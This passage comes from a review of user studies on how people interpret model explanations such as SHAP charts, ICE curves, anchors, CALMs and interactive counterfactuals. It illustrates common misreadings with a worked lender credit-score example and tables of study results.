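Participants made a related error when they added up the effects from several ICE curves to find a way for Alex to reach 50. The table has a "yes" for this question because Xuan and colleagues count it as one the curves can answer, but they can answer it only for changes to a single feature. For the lender's applicant with low income and low savings, adding up the two effects would again predict 120 instead of 80.

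### Why a dashboard and a chatbot did not correct them

After the separate explanations, participants saw all three together on a dashboard. They could now answer each of the four questions with at least one of the explanations, and had to say which one they were using. But many stayed with the one they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the SHAP chart and used the ICE curves for everything.

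The dashboard also could not have corrected the belief that Alex's trends hold for everyone, because all three explanations were about Alex. To correct it, the dashboard would have had to also show an applicant with a different income.

Participants then chose one explanation to explore further with a chatbot. A language model interpreted each question and selected a suitable explanation method, and ordinary software ran that method on the credit model, so the numbers did not come from the language model. The chatbot gave relevant information but did not tell participants that their earlier inference was unsupported. One participant received a global ranking that differed from Alex's SHAP scores and found this "very confusing". Another read about SHAP scores and still believed that the features in a counterfactual explanation must be the important ones. A third preferred to keep using ICE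 curves for rankings because they also showed what would happen if feature values changed.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people need to hear both why the first explanation cannot answer their question and where to find the answer. This is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it. Everyone saw the explanations in the same order, and having already defended their answers aloud could have made them reluctant to change their minds. Someone who started with the dashboard might have used it better. The paper illustrates these two stages with individual cases and does not count how many participants corrected themselves.

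### A chart that contains the condition

One remedy is to show people the interaction directly. A heatmap puts one feature on each axis and colours each square by the model's output. For the lender's model, it would have four squares with the scores 80, 80, 70 and 30, and someone who compared the two savings levels at each income would see when savings affect the score.

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed a heatmap like this to 32 people around Vancouver with no technical knowledge of AI, along with cards illustrating 11 other kinds of information about a model. Participants considered up to four situations, such as selling a house or checking their risk of diabetes, and selected and ranked the cards that would help them. Everybody intuitively understood the cards with feature attributions, but only a few could correctly read the heatmap.

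This is discouraging because the heatmap was the card designed to show how two features work together. But Jin and colleagues do not give the exact number, and they tested paper mock-ups rather than a working tool. A clearer design or some practice might have helped. Several participants liked if-then rules, which can express the same condition in words, and one described them as "like human explanation". However, long rules were hard to follow, and some participants thought the rules were instructions that people had given the AI.

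Participants also tended to read attributions as advice. One participant would have focused on blood sugar rather than calories because its bar was longer, although what people eat affects their blood sugar. Jin and colleagues describe this as ignoring an interaction between the two features. The more basic problem is that one feature can change the other in the real world, which a bar chart of attributions does not show.

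Another participant objected to a curve of house price against size because a small new house can cost more than a large old one. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a complaint about missing interactions, but an additive model can also give the newer house a higher price. The same participant then suggested that the curve should keep all other features close to those of the user's own house, which is essentially an ICE curve. So at least one person without training saw why an average curve might not apply to their own case.

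### Data scientists and planted errors

Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use two popular tools. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems at work, then built six of these problems into an exercise for 11 other data scientists at a large technology company. The exercise used 1994 census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a generalized additive model, the kind Gamut displays, and five had SHAP explanations of a more complex model. All received a printed tutorial.

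On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Most of the problems they noticed were the two general ones. Ten people doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognized that explanations of 20 misclassified cases were not enough to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 opportunities.

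One of those problems looked like a condition on age. Kaur and colleagues had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. The model learned that being 38 was a strong sign of a high income, and the charts correctly showed a spike there. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." So someone can correctly identify when a feature matters to a model and still miss that the condition comes from an error in the data.

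Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But few people in either group wrote that they were suspicious, and the altered charts did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for use. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

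Some participants invented reasons for what they saw. One person who was shown altered charts said that education, marriage and race together indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". This is a particular danger with conditional importance, because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any condition. If a chart wrongly showed that savings mattered only for high-income applicants, a loan officer could easily think of a reason.

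The survey also asked people to describe the chart axes. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis in the explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the plots of a single feature. About half did not understand these axes at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a SHAP value is hard to define in writing and Kaur and colleagues classified answers that merely repeated the axis title as superficial, although some of those people may have known more. But a reader who mistakes an attribution for a prediction cannot draw sensible conclusions from it.

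The charts may cause part of the difficulty. One data scientist in the first exercise complained that a SHAP force plot, which lines up the contributions along a single bar, would require calipers to read. Force plots also seemed to do worse than simple bar charts in later experiments by Collaris, Liang and Willemsen.

### Two meanings of a high score

A legible chart can still mislead someone who expects "importance" to mean something other than what the chart measures. Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology interviewed data scientists about these expectations in 2022. As they explain in Cursor's *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, one family of techniques measures how the prediction responds to a tiny change in a feature. Another replaces the feature's value with other possible values and measures how much the prediction changes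 on average.

Suppose a low-income applicant has £20,000 in savings, and the lender's model adds its 40 points once savings reach £5,000. A slightly different amount would not affect the score, so the first technique gives savings an importance of zero. If half the applicants have less than £5,000, replacing this applicant's savings with other people's would lower the score by 20 points on average. Both results are correct, but a reader who took the zero to mean that the model ignores this applicant's savings would be wrong.

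Cursor reports that many of the data scientists had expectations that did not match what the techniques do, and that some expected a combination of the two. Weerts points out that a high score from the replacement technique does not indicate what would happen if the value went up or down. Four of the nine people in the credit card interviews misread SHAP, which also works by replacing values, in this way. They read a score for the current value as the slope of a curve. Collaris blames the rapid growth of the field, which has brought in many newcomers. Weerts adds that data scientists readily import a well-made Python package that many others use.

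### Feeling sure

People often do not notice these mistakes. The 11 data scientists who missed most of the problems rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In the larger survey, Kaur and colleagues found that people who read the charts more accurately were also more confident, with a correlation of 0.49. But they measured accuracy with questions such as which feature was third most important, which people can answer without understanding when that feature matters.

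According to Xuan and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that users generalized from local feature importance to the model's overall behaviour. Chromik and colleagues connected this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. They argued that simplified local explanations can likewise cause people to overestimate their understanding of a model. The numbers in a SHAP chart for one applicant add up to the score, so someone might think there was nothing more to learn.

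### Turning local scores into a global ranking

Software can also combine local explanations into a global one for its users. The SHAP package, for example, ranks features by their average absolute attribution. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who had experience with explanation tools, and all ten used such rankings in their work. Some knew that these rankings can understate the importance of a feature that rarely matters but has a large effect when it does.

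A feature can also rank high on average but be among the most important for relatively few people. In a model of the same census data, Okeson and colleagues found that income from selling investments ranked third by average attribution but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower average attribution but was in the top three for 34%.

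They then showed seven of the ten developers four rankings instead of one. One ranked features by the average, and the others by the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attribution, the same difference without the top and bottom 5% of cases, and how often the feature was in the top three. Unlike the average, the difference between highest and lowest can distinguish the lender's model from the rival model that gives every saver 8 points. The attributions for savings run from −12 to +12 in the lender's model but only −4 to +4 in the rival, which suggests that savings matter much more for some of the lender's applicants than for others.

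It does not show which applicants those are, and leaving out the extremes can hide them. If only 4% of the lender's applicants had low income, the full range for savings would still be about 21 points, but the range without the top and bottom 5% would be 0.8 points.

Each developer spent about an hour describing what a model had learned, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. With the usual ranking, most talked about three to five highly ranked features. With all four, they became less sure. One said that the new charts had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Five of the seven looked for features on which the rankings disagreed and tried to find out why, which is a good way to start looking for a condition. One attributed the disagreement about investment income to outliers. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if investment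 income mattered a lot for the minority who have any.

Okeson and colleagues hoped to make the developers less certain, and they regard the result as a success. It is probably better than false confidence, but they did not test whether anyone's beliefs about the model became more accurate, and a person can become less certain without learning anything about when a feature matters. Both versions also plotted every individual attribution, so the developers could have seen the variation from the start, but as with the dashboard of Alex's explanations, having the information on the screen was not enough.

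Several developers doubted that they would have time to compare four rankings in their normal work. Two also described trying to "flatten" the rankings into one list by keeping only features that ranked highly on all four. This would be a sensible way to find features that matter for nearly everyone, but it could easily drop a feature like savings, which matters a great deal for one applicant in five and not at all for the rest.

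## Experiments on whether fixed explanations teach people how a model behaves

Few of the people in these interviews found the condition, which is unsurprising because most had explanations that left it out. An experiment can show different groups different explanations and ask everyone the same questions, to test whether people do better when the explanation states the condition. Few researchers have run exactly this test, but some have run similar ones. The explanations in this section are all fixed, meaning that people can study them but cannot edit a case to see how the output changes.

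### When "problems" is a good sign

In Amazon product reviews, the word "problems" predicts a positive review, because customers write things like "no more problems" and "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review, because customers rarely mention the fit unless it was wrong. "Minutes" predicts a positive review for car products, because customers write that they took five minutes to install, but a negative review for pet products, because customers write that they broke within minutes.

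Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested ways to explain words that a model relies on but that people would probably find puzzling. For each of five product categories, they trained a model on 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five. To find puzzling words among those the model relied on, they had a language model estimate which sentiment people would expect each word to convey. Its estimates correlated closely (0.91) with the judgments of the study's 300 online participants.

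Each participant then judged four puzzling words. One group of 50 had only their intuition, and five more groups of 50 had one or two of these tools:

- Examples: 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contain the word.
- Patterns: up to five common phrases for each sentiment, with three reviews for each phrase.
- Distribution: a pie chart of how many reviews with the word are positive and how many are negative.

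Participants decided whether the word was a positive or negative sign, whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence, and in what situations reviewers would use it that way. Participants without a tool got the first question right 50% of the time and both of the first two right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The table shows where each tool led to a statistically significant improvement over that group.

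| Tool | Positive or negative sign | Sign and strength of evidence | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | no | yes | yes |
| Patterns | yes | no (p = 0.056) | yes |
| Distribution | yes | yes | no |
| Examples and distribution | yes | yes | no |
| Patterns and distribution | yes | yes | yes |

The pie chart almost shows the answer to the first question. People who had only the pie chart did well on both judgments but struggled to list valid situations, and they did not rate the system as more helpful or trustworthy than people without any tool did. Patterns are the closest to an explicit condition, since a reader who sees "without any problems" can tell what makes the word positive. Only the combination of patterns and the distribution improved all three results.

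This is encouraging, but the table compares each group only with the people who had no tools, so it doesn't show that patterns are better than examples. Adding a pie chart to the examples seems to have made people worse at listing situations, but that would be odd, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Listing situations is also an easier test than it appears, because participants could copy phrases from the screen. A situation also counted as valid if it fitted the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if that sentiment was wrong. For example, "problems with the zipper" would count for someone who wrongly thought that the word was a bad sign.

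A more basic limitation is that the model Qu and colleagues used, logistic regression, does not include the condition. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so "problems" pushes every review towards positive, including one that complains of problems with the zipper. Participants learned how customers use the word. They could learn this perfectly and still wrongly expect the model to treat "problems with" as evidence of a negative review.

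### Rules that fix a prediction

In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who had earlier developed LIME, proposed explanations called anchors. An anchor is a rule under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same, whatever the other features are. More precisely, a rule A is an anchor for a case x if x satisfies A and

P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ,

where f is the model's prediction, z is a randomly drawn case and τ is a threshold such as 95%.

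Suppose again that the lender approves scores of 60 and above. "Income is high" is an anchor for every high-income applicant, because they all get the loan. For a low-income saver, the anchor is "savings are high", and for the refused applicants it is "income is low and savings are low". A loan officer who reads the first rule can tell that high-income applicants would still get the loan if they lost their savings, but could not tell this from a SHAP value of +2.

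However, a single anchor gives only part of the condition. "Income is high" does not show what happens at low incomes. An applicant with high income and high savings satisfies two anchors, and an officer who saw only "savings are high" might think this applicant needed the savings. The threshold also matters because the lender approves 90% of applicants, so at a threshold of 90%, a rule with no conditions would count as an anchor for everyone who got the loan.

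Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on people. Participants saw anchors, LIME explanations or no explanations, then predicted a model's output for new cases. They could decline to answer if unsure. With anchors, they made fewer mistakes and answered faster, but attempted fewer cases. This suggests that they noticed when a rule no longer applied and held back, which people reading attributions often fail to do.

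The measure is weak because people can avoid mistakes while knowing very little. Someone who knew only that high-income applicants get the loan, and skipped everybody else, would make no mistakes but know nothing about savings. In a later experiment, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) found no clear evidence that anchors helped people predict a model's output, although LIME did help with tables of data.

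### One curve for each condition

Another option is to build the conditions into the model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes conditionally additive local models, or CALMs. Like the models that Gamut displays, a CALM adds up one contribution per feature. The difference is that a feature can have several curves, and the case's other features determine which one applies:

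prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁ | r₁) + f₂(x₂ | r₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ | rₙ),

where rᵢ is the region that the other features put the case in. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

A CALM can reproduce the lender's model exactly. It starts from the average score of 74 and adds 6 for high income or subtracts 24 for low income. It then applies one of two savings curves, depending on income, so a reader who can choose the right curve knows when savings matter. For low-income applicants, high savings add 20 points and low savings subtract 20. For high-income applicants, savings don't change the score, whereas SHAP gave savings +2 or −2.

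The income curve is harder to use because a change in income also changes which savings curve applies. The income curve rises by 30 points, but a high income actually adds 50 points for someone without savings and 10 for a saver. CALM plots mark such places with a dotted line. An arrow shows whether the real change is larger than the curve shows, smaller, or possibly either, as here.

To fit a CALM, an analyst first trains a black-box model. An algorithm then looks for conditions that divide each feature's ICE curves into groups with similar shapes, drops those that add little, and fits the final curves to the data. By default, each feature can have up to four curves.

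On 24 datasets, CALMs were never clearly less accurate than ordinary additive models, and they typically closed about a third of the accuracy gap between those models and a black box. The researchers refitted each CALM on five overlapping parts of the data. For 71% of features, all five fits used the same features as conditions. This figure includes features that never had a condition, so it may overstate how stable the conditions are.

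The researchers then tested the charts on 25 people, ranging from novices to experts in machine learning. They compared the charts with those of a GA²M, an additive model that also has a heatmap for each pair of interacting features it includes. Everyone answered two multiple-choice questions about the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals, once with each kind of chart.

| Correct answers | CALM | GA²M |
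|---|---|---|
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals? | 40% | 12% |
| The other question | 68% | 56% |
| Both questions, all 25 people | 54% | 34% |
| Both questions, the 13 advanced or expert participants | 65% | 31% |
| Both questions, the other 12 participants | 42% | 38% |

The overall difference is statistically significant, but nearly all of it came from people who already knew a lot about machine learning. The last row, derived from the two above it, amounts to ten correct answers with CALM and nine with the heatmaps. With so few people, the benefit for beginners could be larger, but the study provides little evidence that it is.

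The order of the charts is another problem. Everyone used CALM first, after five warm-up questions on which they got 83% right, and had no warm-up for the heatmaps. Participants may have been tired by the time they reached the heatmaps, or they may have been helped by having already thought about the same kind of question. Heatmaps are also easy to beat, since few of the people Jin and colleagues interviewed could read one. The study had no group with SHAP charts or ordinary single curves.

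The instructions taught participants how to choose the curve, for example by using the blue one if a certain feature was above zero and the orange one otherwise. The study therefore tested whether people could apply a condition they were shown, not whether they could discover one. Nearly half the answers with CALM were still wrong.

### What people learn from attribution charts

Attribution charts are much more common than any of these alternatives. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared three ways to draw the same SHAP values. A bar chart gives each feature its own bar. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction for the case being explained. A force plot places all the contributions along a single line.

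In their first experiment, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree saw explanations of predicted house prices. Each person saw two houses, each with a different one of the three charts, and answered nine questions per chart. The questions asked which features contributed most, which way a feature affected the price, and what several features contributed together. The table gives success rates for a typical participant, estimated from the researchers' regression.

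| Chart | Largest contributions | Direction | Combined contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

The force plot did worst, mainly among people who saw it first. The waterfall plot is meant to show that contributions add up, but on the first house it was not significantly better than the bar chart, even for questions about how contributions add up. In a second experiment, Collaris and colleagues gave 279 new people redesigned waterfall and force plots, but the redesign had little effect on the results. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller than in the first experiment. Across both experiments, people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

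The choice of chart therefore matters less than what people try to infer from it. One question was what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. Nobody can tell this from SHAP values, as the example of the low-income saver showed, but 91% of participants answered that the price would rise or fall. Some of the nine people in the credit card interviews made the same mistake.

Collaris and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes a house cheaper. If so, the mistake would be hard to notice, because common sense is often right. Most people would expect savings to improve a credit score, and they would be right about the lender's low-income applicants. If they then saw a chart with an attribution of +2 for a high-income saver, they would be more likely to believe that savings improve everyone's score.

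The main weakness of these experiments is that no group answered the questions without a chart, so the results cannot show how much people learned from the charts. Participants could also see the charts while answering, so the questions about the largest contributions mostly tested whether they could find the longest bars.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 online participants explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and asked them to choose the more accurate model. One model had been trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer. One group saw a placebo explanation, a bar chart of random numbers.

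Besides the placebo, the experiment included SHAP and two kinds of linear regression, ridge and lasso, whose coefficients served as the explanation. Half the participants saw models with 19 numerical features (the "dense" data below). The rest saw models with eight additional features, most of them categorical (the "sparse" data). Each person made ten choices.

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Overall |
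|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |

On sparse data, people succeeded 69.5% of the time with SHAP and 60.2% with a placebo of random numbers, so the real benefit of SHAP was about 9 points. Comparing SHAP with guessing would have put the benefit at almost 20 points. On dense data, SHAP beat the placebo by only 3 points. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with the placebo chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, despite instructions not to rely on this. That strategy would have been right six times out of ten on the sparse data.

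Ridge regression on the sparse data did 13.5 points worse than random numbers. The explanations may not fully account for this gap, because the ridge and lasso groups were also judging different models, so the result doesn't show that a bad explanation is worse than none.

The task is also very different from learning how a model behaves. Someone could correctly choose the New York model because its bars looked sensible, without being able to predict a single price. A person who understood the lender's model completely might still not know whether it was more accurate than another model. The placebo is the most useful part of the design. Studies of conditional explanations would benefit from one, because people might do quite well with a made-up condition that happened to match what they already believed.

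In 2023, Xuan and colleagues published an online experiment on what people infer when an explanation leaves information out. Two hundred people answered questions about four kinds of explanation: feature importance, counterfactuals, plots of the model's decisions, and descriptions of its structure. The explanations contained the answers to only some of the questions. People understood feature importance and the plots best, but these also most often led them to infer things that the explanations did not contain. People were also overconfident about these inferences.

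This is a good reason not to judge explanations by how easy people find them. But the four kinds of explanation contained different information, so the experiment cannot show that being easy to understand caused the mistakes.

### Seeing the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided that problem by giving people the same predictions and changing only how they presented the model. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The simplest version of the model was

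price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

In the first experiment, one group saw this formula applied to each apartment, and another saw only the resulting price. Two more groups used a model with eight features, one with its formula shown and one without. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons, so differences between the groups came from how the models were presented.

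For each new apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed much more accurately than the other groups with a model. Based on the test statistics, the difference was roughly 0.9 standard deviations, and about the same in a second experiment with lower prices. This is a large effect, but these participants had the formula on the screen and could use it to calculate the prediction.

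Participants may also have remembered the two-feature formula. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each price before the model appeared. Those who had seen the formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's prediction than other participants did. This is some of the best evidence in any of these experiments that people learned something from an explanation and used it on a new case.

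The eight-feature model had the opposite result. People who could see all its workings were worse at predicting its output than any other group, including people who saw none of its workings. A complete and accurate description can evidently be too long to help. This matters for conditional explanations, because every condition makes the description longer.

Understanding the simple model did not make people use it better. Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions for typical apartments. But those who saw the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs.

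Seeing the formula even seemed to make one kind of mistake harder to catch. The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model predicted about $1.5 million. That was far too high, because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In reality, the value of a third bathroom presumably depends on how many bedrooms there are. The formula showed that the model had no such condition, but people who could see it corrected the price less than people who could not.

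This effect was roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, smaller than the improvement in predicting the model. It disappeared in the third, where participants estimated every price before they learned there would be a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the unusual apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with the formula again corrected the price less when they received no warning, but the difference was not significant among participants who were warned.

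The harm is real but avoidable, and it involves attention more than understanding. A larger limitation for studying conditional importance is that both models were linear, so participants could safely generalize from one apartment to all the others, as Gamut's users could. Dinu and colleagues later found no evidence that the number of features shown affected people's choices. This hardly contradicts the earlier result, because they varied the length of a bar chart and asked a different question.

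### How much it helps to state the condition

None of these experiments directly answers the question for a model like the lender's. Researchers would need to show one group the savings attributions and tell another that savings add 40 points when income is low and nothing otherwise. They would then remove the explanations and ask both groups to predict scores for applicants on each side of the income threshold. The anchors study came closest, since it compared rules with importance scores and tested people on new cases, but Hase and Bansal's later result makes its findings unsafe to rely on.

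Stating the condition under which a feature matters probably helps. People can't work out from an attribution chart alone what would happen if savings changed, though Collaris and colleagues found that almost everyone answers such questions anyway. Stating the condition at least gives them the information they need to answer correctly. People with CALM curves and people with phrase patterns both did better than their comparison groups, neither of which had attributions.

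The size of the benefit is much less certain. It is probably largest for one short condition that people can remember, and probably shrinks quickly as conditions are added. The CALM paper suggests that readers can take in two curves at a glance but not eight. Even with a few curves and instructions on how to choose between them, people answered only 54% of the questions about bicycle rentals correctly, and beginners did barely better than they had with heatmaps. A lender who wants staff to know when savings matter should tell them the condition and check that they can apply it.

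## Experiments on whether interactive exploration adds understanding

The lender could give its staff a tool for editing applicants' details and let them work out when savings matter, instead of telling them. Staff can see more of the model's behaviour with an editor than with a fixed chart, and they may remember a pattern better if they found it themselves. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by comparing people who could explore a model with people who could not.

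### Editing applicants to a master's programme

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found a clear benefit from interactive exploration. Their online experiment had 199 participants, most of whom knew little about algorithms. A linear model sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, by adding up weighted contributions from fifteen attributes, such as test scores.

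One group saw only a list of the attributes, and the other four each used a different interface. Two of the interfaces were interactive, letting people change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision. The other two were static, and people could only browse a fixed set of applicants. One interactive and one static interface also showed the model's workings, with a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the total.

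Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more, or how the model would classify a new applicant. Three questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. For example, people had to say what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Most people would correctly guess that better grades improve an applicant's chances, but they can't use common sense to predict the effect of an attribute without a name.

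| Group | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (of 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, with workings | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with workings | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

People who could edit applicants got about 1.6 more questions right than people with the matching static version, a large effect of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. They also took more than four minutes longer. Showing people how the model worked added about 0.7 correct answers. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the model.

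The paper's figures are somewhat higher, at two extra correct answers for interactivity and one for the workings. They seem to come from a regression that counts people who saw only the list as users of a static interface. The paper also says that all four interfaces beat the list, but the plain static version's improvement was not significant. The benefit of interactivity is still clear after these corrections.

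The cause is less clear. People could take as long as they liked, and those with static versions stopped earlier. Editing may have helped partly by keeping people interested, which is useful but does not mean they learned more per minute. The interface may also have stayed open during the quiz, since the paper describes the time as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If so, people with an interactive version could have entered the applicant described in a question, made the change and read off the answer.

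### Higher ratings without better answers

Later results were less encouraging. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) also let people change a case and see how the prediction changed. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using two datasets, or guessed someone's profession from a short biography, using a third. On both reoffending datasets, participants with interactive explanations were more likely to find the model's help useful. But Liu and colleagues did not find that interactive explanations improved decisions on any of the three datasets.

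This does not show that people failed to learn how the models worked, because a loan officer who understands the lender's model may still not know who will repay. In an exploratory part of the study that addresses this question more directly, Liu and colleagues asked participants which features they found important for predicting reoffending. Those with interactive explanations tended to focus on age, race and other demographic features, and less often named the features ranked highest by a measure of correlation. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

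Liu and colleagues suggest that exploration might have reinforced people's existing biases. That is plausible, since someone who already suspects that age matters will probably edit age first, see the prediction change and take that as confirmation. But the correlation measure gives each feature one number for all defendants, so a participant who had discovered that age mattered a lot for a small group could look mistaken.

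In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) measured understanding directly. In their laboratory study, 80 people advised a fictional customer, Marianne, about the price a model had quoted for her car insurance. Everyone saw a card for each feature with its SHAP value in euros. Half the participants could also explore the explanation by sorting the cards and opening a page for each feature that showed what Marianne would pay if its value were different. Independently of this, half received background information, such as how the model works and an insurance expert's notes on how each feature can affect a price.

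With the interface still open, participants judged 22 statements as true or false, or said they didn't know.

| Group | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Background information | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Exploration made people significantly more satisfied, but they did no better on the statements, averaging 14.68 against 15.13 for people who could not explore. Given the number of participants and the spread of their scores, a true gain of more than about one statement is unlikely. Background information seemed to help more, but that difference just missed significance (p = 0.06).

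However, exploration was unlikely to help much with these statements, because the cards that everyone saw already contained most of the information needed. The statements were about whether a feature affected Marianne's price, whether its effect was positive or negative, and whether it would have a different effect for someone else. The extra pages would have been more useful for a question such as what Marianne would pay with a different car, but the paper doesn't describe any statements of that kind.

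Bove and colleagues describe their results as the opposite of those in the admissions experiment, and suggest that people may expect so little openness from insurers that any attempt at it pleases them. The results on understanding differ, but the ratings are hard to compare because Cheng and colleagues asked people about trust and how well they understood the model, not how satisfied they were with the explanations.

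### More control or more information?

In all three studies, people who could explore also had access to more information than those who could not, which makes a positive result like the one for university admissions hard to interpret.

The plain static version of the admissions interface showed 20 applicants. Each had fifteen attributes, so two applicants would nearly always differ in several ways, and a reader could not tell which difference had changed the decision. Someone with an editor could change only one attribute. The better scores could therefore come from seeing these one-change comparisons, and a printed list of them might have worked just as well.

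For the lender's model, a page listing the four scores (80, 80, 70 and 30) contains everything an editor could reveal. If officers with an editor understood the model better than officers with this page, it would have to be because they chose the edits themselves. This matters in practice because the page takes less work to produce, and officers with an editor can miss the condition if they stop after the wrong edit.

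To separate the effect of control from the effect of information, an experiment needs informational parity: the groups it compares must have access to the same information. Even then, people with more control may look at more of that information or at different parts of it. A stricter design would record one officer's edits and play them back to another, so that both see the same scores in the same order but only the first can choose edits to test a hunch.

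### Three ways to control counterfactuals

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* to compare different modes of interactivity while keeping the available information equal. They say they know of no earlier study that did this. The 64 participants were students of technical subjects, nearly half of them in computer science, and most knew little or nothing about explainable AI.

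The researchers generated an artificial dataset with five input features, called A to E, so that participants could not rely on common sense. A, B and C affected a yes-or-no outcome. D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. The researchers trained a random forest to predict the outcome, and participants had to work out how the features were related by studying counterfactual explanations.

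Each participant had 30 minutes with the same ten cases. For each case, they could ask for ten counterfactuals, and could repeat the request as often as they liked. The program searched for cases that would get the opposite prediction and kept those with the smallest value of

Σ wᵢ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| / rangeᵢ,

where xᵢ is the original value of feature i, xᵢ′ is its value in the counterfactual and wᵢ is a weight. A higher weight makes the program less willing to change that feature. The program could also exclude a feature, so that its value had to stay the same.

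Three groups differed in who chose these settings. In the fixed group, all the weights were equal and the program excluded nothing. In the randomized group, the computer chose new weights and exclusions for every request, and participants could see them but not change them. In the user-controlled group, participants chose the settings with sliders.

An officer could use such controls on the applicant whom the lender's model refused for low income and low savings. If the officer excluded savings, every counterfactual would have to raise the income. The officer would learn that a high income is enough to get the loan even with low savings, which is half of the income condition.

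After the 30 minutes, participants said which features affected the outcome, predicted the outcome for new cases, and chose changes that would reverse it. They could score up to 10 points.

| | Fixed | Randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
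| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

Neither objective understanding nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. Kölmel and colleagues had expected the randomized group to do best on both, because those participants got varied counterfactuals without having to operate the sliders.

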